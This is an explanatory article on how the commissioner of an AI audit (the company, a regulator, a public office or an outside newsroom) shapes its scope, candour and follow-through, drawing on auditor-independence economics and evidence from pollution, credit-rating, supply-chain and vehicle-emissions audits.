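# Who commissions an AI audit, and how that shapes what it finds

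## What an AI audit is and who can commission one

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or runs it, against stated criteria. The system may be a tool that ranks job applicants, the software that chooses what a social network shows its users, a formula that a welfare agency uses to flag claims, or a general-purpose language model. Auditors look for problems such as bias, error, breaches of law and weak security. The system's owner, a customer, a regulator, a state audit office or a newspaper may commission an audit, and whoever does so usually sets its terms.

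Those terms can affect an audit's scope, candour and follow-through. Scope means the systems, questions, data and period that the audit covers. Candour is how fully and plainly the auditor reports what it found, including bad news. Follow-through is what the auditee, a regulator or others do about the findings. An audit can be strong in one respect and weak in another. For example, an auditor may report with complete candour on only one narrow question, or a broad and candid report may lead to no changes.

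The word "audit" has a strict sense and a loose one. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the international standards body ISO, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering evidence and judging how far an organisation meets set criteria. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum of four British regulators, uses the word for almost any assessment of an algorithmic system. It distinguishes governance audits, which check policies and paperwork; empirical audits, which measure a system's effects from its inputs and outputs; and technical audits, which examine the data, code and methods. An outsider can often do an empirical audit without the owner's help, as the Wall Street Journal did in 2021 when it set up 100 automated accounts to learn what TikTok would recommend to them. A technical audit needs the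 owner's consent or a legal power.

The regulators also heard that auditors had few agreed standards to work to, and they concluded that an audit without such standards can offer advice but no assurance. Whoever writes the terms of an audit can therefore choose the standards it uses. Terminology is also still unsettled. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on audits of how AI components and their surroundings work together. Only 44.8% of the documents used the term "auditor", and most of those did not indicate the auditor's position or qualifications.

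### The four roles

In an audit, an auditor examines the system or practices of an organisation, called the auditee. The commissioner orders the audit and sets its terms, and may or may not pay for it. The readers are the people who rely on the report, who may be managers, customers, regulators, investors, or members of the public whom the system affects.

Accountants have long separated these roles. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022) is the Malaysian edition of their international standard for checking things other than past financial figures. It calls the auditee the responsible party, the auditor the practitioner, the commissioner the engaging party and the readers the intended users. The auditee may also be the commissioner, and may be one of the readers but not the only one. If nobody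 else will read the report, the auditor and auditee can still agree to follow the standard's principles, but the auditor must then state that the report is for the auditee's use alone, so it gives the public no assurance.

Under the same standard, the auditor cannot also be the commissioner, but a newspaper that investigates a system on its own initiative is both. When a law requires an audit, the legislature and the company split the commissioner's role. The legislature orders the work and sets some of the terms, and the company often picks the auditor and negotiates the rest.

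### What a commissioner can decide

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared American audit systems in fields such as finance, environmental protection and health care. They sorted the differences under five headings: how the target and scope are set, how independent the auditor is in selection and pay, what access the auditor has, what professional standards apply, and what must happen afterwards. Broken down further, with control over drafts added, these give eight decisions that a commissioner may hold:

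- who the auditor is;
- what the auditor earns, and from whom;
- which question the audit asks;
- what data, code and staff the auditor can reach;
- who sees the draft and can ask for changes;
- whether the report comes out, and in what form;
- whether the auditor gets the next contract or loses this one;
- whether anyone has to respond to the findings.

A company can use some of these powers to soften a report, but they also have legitimate uses. Reading a draft lets the company correct factual errors, and limiting publication may protect trade secrets or security. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving companies a structured chance to correct errors without letting them influence the conclusions.

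Most AI audits follow one of six arrangements. In a voluntary auditee-paid audit, a company chooses and pays an auditor without being legally required to. In a mandated auditee-paid audit, the law requires the audit, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor. A government agency may hire a consultancy to do the audit. A public audit office, such as a national court of audit, examines government using legal powers and its own budget. A regulator may inspect a company itself. In an outside audit, journalists, campaigners or academics examine a system without being commissioned by its owner. Who usually makes each decision is shown below, though some contracts and laws differ.

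| Decision | Voluntary, auditee-paid | Mandated, auditee-paid | Agency hires a consultancy | Public audit office | Regulator's own inspection | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Auditee | Auditee, within legal limits | Agency | Office, from its own staff | Regulator, from its staff or an expert it calls in | Auditor starts the work itself |
| Fee | Auditee | Auditee | Agency | Office's own budget | Usually the regulator's budget | Newsroom, university or donors |
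| Question | Auditee, by contract | Law sets a minimum; auditee settles the rest | Agency | Office | Regulator, within its remit | Auditor |
| Access to data and model | Auditee | Auditee, subject to any legal duty | Agency, and the vendor if there is one | Office, by legal power | Regulator, by legal power | Mostly public outputs |
| Review of drafts | Auditee, if the contract allows | Auditee, if contract and law allow | Agency | Auditee comments; office decides | Company may comment; regulator decides | Auditor decides whether to show the target |
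| Publication | Auditee | Law, where it demands disclosure; otherwise auditee | Agency, subject to public-records law | Office | Regulator | Auditor |
| Renewal or dismissal | Auditee | Auditee, within legal limits | Agency | Outside the auditee's control | Outside the company's control | No contract to renew |
| Duty to respond | Only what the auditee accepts | Only what the law lays down | Agency decides | Government answers to parliament | Regulator can enforce the law | None, apart from public pressure |

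The agency column combines two different situations. An agency may hire a consultancy to test a vendor's product, as a careful customer would. It may also hire one to examine a system the agency runs itself. In that case it is both commissioner and auditee, and has much the same powers as a private company buying its own audit.

Regulators have used the powers in the fifth column. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum cites a case in which the Australian competition authority inspected the algorithms of Trivago, a hotel-comparison site, and found that the rankings favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions, rather than the cheapest rates. Such access is normal in older fields. Raji and colleagues found some route to confidential information in every audit system they surveyed, and contrasted this with how hard it is for outsiders to get access to AI products.

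### First, second and third parties

Writers on auditing often sort audits by "party", but they define the parties differently. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) calls an audit first-party if a company's own staff do it, second-party if a contractor does it, and third-party if the auditor has no contractual relationship with the target. Under these definitions, a consultancy that a company pays to audit it is a second party, and an investigative newsroom is a third party.

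They credit the scheme to *Outsider Oversight*, which shares an author with their own paper but defines the terms differently. For Raji and colleagues, who wrote *Outsider Oversight*, a second-party auditor is the other side of a contract, such as a public body buying software, or someone whom that side hires. A third party is an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically to do the audit. Raji and colleagues add that work by journalists, academics and non-profit groups, however important, does not conventionally count as auditing. ISO also treats customers as second parties, and it reserves "third party" for independent auditing organisations, such as certifiers, and for regulators.

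These schemes can classify the same audit differently. In 2018 Facebook engaged Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit, to assess how its presence in Myanmar affected human rights. Raji and colleagues cite this as a third-party audit. Costanza-Chock and colleagues would class it as second-party, because Facebook engaged the assessor. ISO counts audits done "by, or on behalf of, the organization itself" as first-party, which, read literally, could include this one.

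People tend to call paid contractors third parties, and the four British regulators do too. Brundage and colleagues, writing about frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), use "third party" for private auditors with inside access. Developers typically grant this access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Even Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe New York City's 2021 law on hiring tools as requiring "third-party audits", although the companies it covers can hire their own auditors.

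The label "third-party" matters because readers take it as a sign that the auditor is independent of the company. When pymetrics, a maker of candidate-screening software, promoted a peer-reviewed "third-party audit" of its product, many members of the research community where the study appeared objected in an open letter. The company had funded the study, and several of its employees were co-authors. Asking who chose the auditor and who paid is safer than relying on the label.

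### Independence by degrees

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 3 for "principal independence", meaning who controls the auditor. The scale was designed for audits of AI agents, systems that plan and act with limited supervision, but it fits other audits well enough. At grade 0, a system's operators review their own work. At grade 1, a second team in the same organisation and reporting line reviews it. At grade 2, the auditee engages and pays a separate organisation. At grade 3, someone other than the auditee, such as a regulator or an insurer, appoints and pays the auditor, who also has enforceable rights of access. The paper places most third-party algorithmic audits today at grade 2.

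This is more informative than treating independence as a yes-or-no question, as professional codes tend to do. The auditee can pressure both an internal team and a hired firm, but the hired firm has other clients and its staff do not report to the auditee's managers.

The scale still has gaps. Grade 2 covers both voluntary and legally required audits that the company pays for, though a law may prevent the company from choosing the audit's question or deciding whether to publish the results. Grade 3 combines outside payment with enforceable access, but an auditor can have one without the other. A newspaper, for example, takes no money from the company it investigates and has no right to see the company's code, so it has no obvious place on the scale. Ghanem and Al-Bander order the grades by the auditor's incentives, and evidence is needed to establish whether higher grades produce wider, franker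 or more effective audits.

### A survey of the trade

Costanza-Chock and colleagues carried out the fullest early study of the people who audit AI. They listed 438 people at 189 organisations with some part in AI auditing, interviewed leading figures in the field, and surveyed contacts at every organisation on the list. Of the 152 people who replied, only 56 had taken part in an audit. Twelve identified as first-party auditors, 16 as second-party and 11 as third-party, and respondents could choose more than one role. Most replies came from the United States, Britain and the European Union. The researchers warn that the sample may not represent the field, and the answers are auditors' own accounts of their work.

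The auditors focused more on what they could measure. About 77% said they assessed accuracy and fairness statistics, while 51% checked whether people harmed by a system had a way to report it. Just 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools, which leaves much of an audit for the auditor and client to negotiate.

No first-party auditor reported lacking necessary access to data or technical details, while 58% of second-party auditors (contractors) and 50% of third-party auditors (outsiders) did. The groups are far too small to show whether contractors and outsiders differ, but the figures suggest that a contract doesn't guarantee an auditor the necessary access.

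Half of the third-party auditors said they always disclosed their results, whereas 30% of first- and second-party auditors said they could do so half the time or less. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven supplied any documentation and four linked to results. Several cited confidentiality agreements with clients. Yet 82% of respondents thought the law should require disclosure of at least the key results. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the audit consultancy ORCAA, told the researchers that she could not demand disclosure because clients "simply won't hire me". She was describing only her own market, but respondents named her most often when asked who was best in the field.

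The auditors ranked companies' unwillingness to have an audit and the cost of doing one as their two biggest barriers. When an audit did go ahead, the most common unmet need was a commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time. Of 43 auditors, 28 (65%) said they lacked this, and 23 (53%) said they lacked the power to require changes before a system went into use. Four in five had recommended changes that the auditee never made, but this may have happened to some of them only once, so the figure doesn't show how many recommendations companies ignore. The researchers did not break these answers down by who had commissioned the audit.

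## How selection and payment act on an auditor's judgement

An auditor who finds a serious fault in a system can report it or pass the system anyway. If the auditee chose the auditor and pays the fee, the auditor may lose future work by reporting the fault. The auditor can lose more by passing the system, but only if somebody finds out. DeAngelo analysed this choice for financial auditors in *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation* (1981) and extended the analysis the same year in *Auditor size and audit quality*.

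### A simple model

A simplified version of DeAngelo's argument needs four quantities:

- p, the chance that a false pass comes to light;
- L, the auditor's loss if it does, including lost clients, damages and fines;
- q, the chance that bad news loses the client;
- V, the present value of the future profit that the auditor expects from that client.

An auditor who cares only about money reports the failing when

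p × L > q × V

To take invented figures, suppose that a client brings the auditor a profit of $200,000 a year for five years. At a discount rate of 10%, which allows for money being worth less the later it arrives, V is about $758,000. If reporting bad news has an even chance of losing the client (q = 0.5), honesty has an expected cost of about $379,000. If exposure would cost the auditor $2 million, honesty makes financial sense only if the auditor thinks that p, the chance of a false pass coming to light, is above about 0.19. The model leaves out conscience and professional pride, which may keep an auditor honest even when keeping quiet would make more money.

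DeAngelo argued that competition does not remove V, although rival auditors might be expected to bid the fee down to cost. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out her reasoning. An auditor's costs fall as it learns a client's business, so the incumbent can do later audits more cheaply than a newcomer could. Bidders for a new client know this, so they offer a first-year price below cost, a practice called low-balling, and expect to recover the loss from later fees. In the example, competing auditors would accept a loss of up to $758,000 to win the client. At that loss, the winner would break even only if it kept the client for all five years, which gives the client leverage over the auditor.

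Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing. A later review, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), cited some evidence that low-balling makes auditors more willing to go along with a client, as well as research to the contrary.

DeAngelo's second paper defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both discover a breach and report it. The inequality covers only the decision to report. Discovery depends on where and how hard the auditor looks, and a commissioner can prevent it by setting a narrow scope. An auditor who expects to lose out by reporting bad news also has a reason to search less thoroughly, since missing a fault is easier to excuse than hiding one.

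### Guaranteed terms, back-checks and liability

A guaranteed term lowers q × V. If the client must keep the auditor for five years and cannot renew the contract, bad news costs the auditor no audit fees from that client, and even a small chance of exposure makes honesty more profitable. The pressure returns if the client may grant a second five-year term at the same profit. At the start of the first term, the second is worth about $471,000, and p has to exceed only about 0.12. By the last report before the renewal decision, V is back at $758,000 and the threshold at 0.19. The guarantee also doesn't remove the pressure from other services that the auditor hopes to sell. Moore and colleagues note that by 1999 such services brought in 66% of revenues and 70% of profits at the major accounting firms.

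Back-checks raise p. If a second auditor re-examines a random quarter of the systems and catches 80% of the false passes among them, p is at least 0.2, just over the threshold in the example. This works only if the second auditor does not depend on the same client and an auditor whose work fails the check suffers for it.

Legal liability raises L, the auditor's loss when a false pass is exposed. If only one false pass in twenty comes to light, L has to exceed about $7.6 million for an honest audit to be the more profitable choice. Courts sometimes hold auditors liable. After the American drugstore chain Phar-Mor filed for bankruptcy in 1992, a federal jury found its former auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, liable to a group of investors. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* reports that the firm had failed to detect manipulations that overstated earnings by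 $985 million over three years.

An auditor may escape a penalty even after a client's false accounts are discovered. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the auditor in 93 of 533 such cases, or 17%. The right figure is hard to know, because auditors are unlikely to be complicit every time. Private lawsuits have also become less of a threat. In *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability*, Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan (2020) found that shareholders were suing auditors less often and courts were dismissing more of the cases, and concluded that better auditing could not fully explain the decline.

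Heavier liability can also make audits worse. *Auditor Reputation Losses, Legal Liability Damages, and Standards* (Rothenberg, 2016) models an auditor who already fears for its reputation. If it must also pay damages for breaching a standard, the auditor may accept the risk of a breach and do worse work than if only its reputation were at stake.

### The reputation argument

Much of L may come from an auditor's other clients. DeAngelo argued that an auditor tempted to please one client must also consider the profits it would lose if it were caught cheating and its other clients left. A large firm has more clients and therefore more to lose, so DeAngelo expected large firms to be more independent.

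In the model, the more clients an auditor has, the lower the chance of exposure needed to make honesty more profitable. Suppose that every client is worth the same V, that the auditor has N other clients, and that exposure would drive away one in five of them. The loss from exposure, L, is then 0.2 × N × V. V cancels, and with q = 0.5 honesty is more profitable when the chance of exposure, p, is above 2.5/N. That threshold is 0.025 for an auditor with 100 other clients and 0.125 for one with 20. With only two other clients it is 1.25, so even certain exposure would not make honesty more profitable.

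The prospect of future profit from clients both tempts auditors to compromise their judgement and discourages them from doing so. Arruñada's *Audit Quality* (2000) therefore treats the spread of an auditor's fee income across clients as the key private incentive for good work.

Some clients also want an auditor known for being strict. Simunic and Stein discuss companies that replace a satisfactory local accountant with a well-known national firm when they first sell securities to the public. They say the firm's brand makes the company's figures more credible to investors. An honest company can benefit from passing a strict audit, provided readers know which auditors are strict.

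In *Does Size Matter?*, Reynolds and Francis (2000) tested whether dependence on fees made auditors lenient at what were then the Big Five accounting firms. Each firm's largest client accounted for less than 0.2% of the sales the firm audited nationally. But clients averaged around 8% of the sales audited by the local office that signed their reports, enough for the loss of a big one to hurt. The study found that these offices were stricter with their larger clients. Among 2,439 companies in potential financial distress, an office's larger clients were more likely to receive a formal warning that they might not survive the coming year. In a wider sample, larger clients also appeared to have less room to manage their reported earnings.

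This is good evidence that auditors' fear of lawsuits or a damaged reputation can outweigh their dependence on a large client. But clients chose and paid all of these auditors, so the comparison cannot measure how strict the same offices would have been if someone else had hired them.

Evidence is mixed on whether larger firms do better audits. Moore and colleagues judged it inconclusive, and pointed out that a partner's career may depend on a single account even when the firm's survival does not. Francis has since written that his early studies suggested large firms did better audits, but that later research finds this only under certain conditions. Kedia and colleagues found that the SEC was significantly less likely to charge the largest firms. That could mean these firms do better audits, or that they are less likely to be punished for bad ones.

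The argument has particular weaknesses for AI audits. Many errors stay hidden. Investors notice when a bond defaults, but nobody may notice that a hiring tool wrongly rejects people, because each applicant sees only their own rejection. Some auditors will also have few possible clients. A firm that works only for frontier AI developers, for example, is near the bottom of the range in the calculation above.

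Readers also struggle to judge the quality of an audit. *Auditor reputation, client IPOs, and audit firm data breaches* describes auditing as a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot easily judge even after receiving it. It cites studies in which auditors' reputations fell once their lapses became public. But Costanza-Chock and colleagues found in their survey that AI auditors publish little that would reveal a lapse.

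The managers who hire auditors may also prefer one with a reputation for leniency. According to Quartz, Elizabeth Cowle and Stephen Rowe studied 358 American audit firms over 13 years and found that each flaw an auditor reported in clients' internal controls was associated with a 2.2% drop in the auditor's client growth. An auditor that reports bad news may therefore lose future clients as well as the one it offends, and V in the simple model does not include those future clients.

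### Auditor shopping

A client can obtain a false pass even if every auditor reports what it believes. Suppose a system is defective and each competent auditor has a 70% chance of failing it. A client that must publish the first result gets a pass 30% of the time. If the client can try three auditors, whose errors are independent, and publish only a pass, it gets one unless all three fail the system. All three fail it about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so the client gets a pass about 66% of the time.

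Shopping for an auditor also makes every published pass less informative. Suppose half of all systems are defective, and any one audit passes 90% of sound systems and 30% of defective ones. If each client gets one audit, a quarter of the systems that pass are defective. If each client can try up to three auditors and publish any pass, the share rises to about 40%. A reader who sees only the published report cannot tell how many auditors the client tried.

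Shopping around for an auditor helps the client more when competent auditors disagree. If three auditors each had a 30% chance of passing a system but always reached the same verdict, consulting all three would leave the client's chance of a pass at 30%. In 2009 research on credit ratings, Skreta and Veldkamp identified the growing complexity of financial products as the trigger for ratings inflation. Agencies' forecasts vary more for complex products, so the issuer can pick the most flattering one, even if each agency's forecast is unbiased. AI auditors have similar room to disagree, since few use a standardised framework. A company might also shop with a single auditor, by commissioning several tests and publishing only the best result.

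*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) combines shopping with the temptation to please. In its model, a rating agency sets its fee, examines an investment and shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it publishes the rating. Since no issuer buys a bad rating, the agency earns a fee only from good ones, and it inflates its ratings whenever the fee exceeds the expected loss from damage to its reputation. This is the inequality from the simple model with q equal to 1 and V equal to a single fee.

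A rating agency's incentive to inflate ratings grows with the number of investors who take them at face value, because the issuer can charge those investors more. It also grows with the issuer's importance to the agency. Investors might learn more from two agencies' ratings than from one, but a second agency also gives the issuer another chance to shop for a favourable rating. Bolton and colleagues found that, for a broad range of assumptions, a market with two agencies is less efficient than a monopoly. More choice of auditors therefore does not guarantee better audits.

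Bolton and colleagues argued that issuers should have to pay before they see a proposed rating, and that agencies should have to disclose every rating they produce. Payment in advance removes the agency's reward for a favourable rating, but the issuer could still hide an unfavourable one, so disclosure matters too. Bolton and colleagues add that an agency that has already been paid may put less effort into being accurate. Neither change would stop a client from going straight to an auditor it already knows to be lenient.

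### Bias without dishonesty

Moore and colleagues argued in their 2006 article that most professionals with a conflict of interest sincerely believe their own slanted conclusions. They considered it the exception for an auditor to know the truth and decide whether to tell it, as described so far. They called the gradual build-up of pressure "moral seduction".

People with a stake in a conclusion give more attention to evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more critically. They are also more willing to endorse someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, and an auditor usually starts from accounts or documents the client has prepared. Small concessions can also grow. Moore and colleagues imagined an auditor who accepts a borderline practice in the first year. In the second, the client goes slightly further, and the auditor accepts it because objecting would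 cast doubt on the earlier decision. By the third, the auditor is approving a clear violation to avoid admitting past errors, and by the fourth, the auditor and client are both taking part in a cover-up.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether auditors' judgement depends on whom they work for. The participants were 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five cases where accounting standards gave no clear answer, and decided whether the company's treatment complied with the standards. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved 29% of the treatments on average, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

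The cases were hypothetical and no fee was at stake, so the experiment cannot show how large the bias is in real audits. A second measure, the auditors' own valuations, showed an effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. However, the auditors had reason to be careful, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after the Enron scandal.

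Two further experiments tested whether people could set a bias aside when they had a financial reason to. Participants, who were not auditors, first valued a company as advocates and then gave a private valuation that only the experimenters would see. In one experiment, they acted as agents for a buyer or a seller and earned a bonus if their private valuation was close to that of a panel of impartial experts. The private valuations were also biased, which suggests that the participants believed them.

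Unconscious bias weakens some of the remedies in the simple model. An auditor who sincerely believes a system is sound does not expect its pass to be exposed as false, so it puts p close to zero. Raising L therefore has little effect on its judgement, though it may still make the auditor work more carefully. Changing who hires the auditor deals with the source of the bias, because the auditor no longer has the same reason to hope for a pass.

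Bias of this kind also leaves little evidence, because auditors who believe their biased opinions have no reason to write a memo admitting to corruption. At hearings in 2000, SEC commissioners looked for an email or memo that would prove deliberate corruption, and the accounting industry replied that nobody had shown that consulting work had tainted a single audit.

### Auditors the auditee does not pay

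An auditor paid by the state or an insurer has no contract with the auditee to lose, but it may still drift towards serving the auditee's interests, which economists call capture. Writers usually trace the idea to George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there.

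Stigler argued that regulation generally comes to serve the industry it covers. According to ProMarket (2021), he reasoned that a small group of producers can organise more easily than many poorly informed consumers, and can reward politicians with lobbying support, campaign money and later jobs. An essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article, also in ProMarket, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The same imbalance can still affect an audit, because a company has more reason to contest a critical report line by line than a member of the public has to read it.

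Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985; journal version 1986) examines hierarchies in which a principal, such as a legislature, relies on a supervisor to report on an agent. If the supervisor and the agent can both gain by keeping something from the principal, they may form a coalition. Tirole concluded that such coalitions can considerably reduce both the effort put into supervision and the information that reaches the principal.

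The agent may offer the supervisor favours instead of money, so q × V can be large even without a fee. Suppose a public inspector expects to move to the company under inspection, for $100,000 a year more than the state pays, and expects to lose the offer by writing a harsh report. Over five years, at the same 10% discount rate, the extra pay is worth about $379,000, the same as the private auditor's expected cost of honesty in the first example. Moore and colleagues describe such moves from auditor to client as common in accounting, including from Arthur Andersen to Enron.

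Depending on the company for information can have a similar effect. An inspector who lacks the staff to analyse a model independently has to ask the company's engineers how it works, and may soften a report to keep their cooperation. Legal power to demand documents reduces this dependence, because the company has to hand them over even if it disliked the last report. This power is less useful when the inspector doesn't know which documents to ask for.

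An auditor can come to share the auditee's outlook without any exchange of favours. Moore and colleagues cite experiments in which even a superficial link with one side led people to read ambiguous information in that side's favour. An auditor who trained with the auditee's staff, or who works beside them for years, has a much stronger link. Moore and colleagues also cite several studies in which auditors' independence and the quality of their decisions declined as the relationship with a client lengthened. Long guaranteed terms therefore make it safer for an auditor to report bad news, but also give the auditor more time to start seeing the system as its makers do.

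## What pollution, credit-rating and other audits show

To test whether auditors are more lenient when the auditee chooses and pays them, researchers need either a second, independent measurement of whatever the auditor examined or a comparison between auditors working on different terms. Published AI audits rarely allow either. Some older audit markets do, and the best evidence comes from audits of factory pollution in India.

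### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year field experiment they ran with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the study chose and paid a private firm to do the audit. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in waste water and chimney gases, and sent their report to the plant and the regulator.

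The rules already included safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Among plants that reported a payment, the average was about 24,000 rupees ($480), but a full set of measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

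The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed under the existing one.

| Term of the audit | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant | Random assignment by the researchers |
| Source of the fee | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
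| Size of the fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | A flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Back-checks | None that auditors knew of | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely readings matched the back-checks |

Duflo and colleagues designed these changes to support each other. A higher fee achieves little if a plant can make side payments and nobody checks the readings. Back-checks are weak if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

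Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at a sample of plants in the usual system. The legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met this limit and that 73% had readings between 75% and 100% of it. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, 56% of back-check readings met the legal limits, and the auditors' reports overstated that share by 29 percentage points.

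Under the reformed system, the overstatement fell by roughly 80%, to about 5 points. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Several firms, 15 of them in the second year, worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed system, so the result is not due to better auditors having signed up for that system.

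The experiment's detailed results show that the reform removed between 50% and 70% of the auditors' under-reporting. Duflo and colleagues' introduction instead describes readings under the reformed system as "50% to 70% higher", and later authors have often mistakenly repeated this as a statement about emission levels.

The plants also polluted less under the reformed system. About six months after the last audit visits, a survey found their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group accounted for part of the estimated effect, which fell by nearly half when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

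Almost all of the reduction under more honest auditing came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The likely reason is that the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from the regulator. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for readings less than 1.5 times the limit.

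The reforms were introduced together, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of paying auditors from a central pool. The evidence on the separate parts is only suggestive. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution in the reformed group rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, but the researchers had not randomised the timing. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors became more accurate at plants in the usual system after a back-check there.

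The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. Each year, about 30% of the plants in the reformed system filed no audit, which was not significantly different from the share in the usual system. The plants that did not file may have included the worst polluters. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution.

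### Changing who pays

Two other studies come closer to isolating the effect of who pays. One uses a change in who paid the American credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. The agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in borrowers' finances cannot explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

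Jiang and colleagues estimate that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. This saved the issuer about 0.1 percentage points in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, which suggests a conflict of interest.

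However, higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same change and found that agencies paid by issuers became better and faster at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. This suggests that S&P had previously been too harsh. An agency might also learn more about a company that is its client. Both studies found that ratings rose, but they reached different conclusions about whether investors were worse off.

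Investors who pay for credit ratings have their own interests in the result. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports preliminary evidence that people acting as raters leaned towards their investor client's position. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating.

The other study concerns factories that supply large consumer brands. Brands send auditors to check for child labour, unpaid wages, blocked fire exits and other breaches of their codes of conduct. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The study compared audits of the same factory over time, so stable differences between factories can't explain the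 results. It also adjusted for the year, the size and training of the audit team, and whether the visit was a follow-up.

Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did, an average of about 5.9 instead of 6.5. The brand nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews gave no sign that it based the decision on a factory's record. But payment was not assigned at random, and nobody inspected the factories a second time, so the figures cannot show how many violations the auditors missed or left out under either arrangement.

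The make-up of the audit team mattered about as much as who paid for the audit. Teams recorded 4% fewer violations if one of their members had audited the factory before. All-female teams recorded about 6% more than all-male teams, and mixed teams about 7% more. Each additional training course taken by the team's most highly trained member was associated with 0.14 more violations. These findings fit the idea that familiarity and habit, as well as money, affect what auditors notice.

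The 8% difference is much smaller than the 80% reduction in Gujarat, but the two studies measured different things in different industries, so the figures are not directly comparable. In the supply-chain study, brands nearly always decided which factories to audit, even if the factory paid. Besides changing who paid, the Gujarat reform took the choice of auditor away from the plant, raised the fee and added checks. The contrast is consistent with who pays having a modest effect when someone else controls the other terms.

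### Competition for customers

An auditor may be lenient even when no single customer matters much to it. In New York State, drivers choose among private garages for their yearly emissions test. The state fixed the price, at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete on price, but they could attract customers by passing their cars and then earn far more from servicing and repairs than from the test.

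*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million car emissions tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate 0.07 percentage points higher. Since only 7% of cars failed, this amounts to about one failure in a hundred becoming a pass. The result held after the researchers adjusted for the car's model, age and mileage, the year and the neighbourhood.

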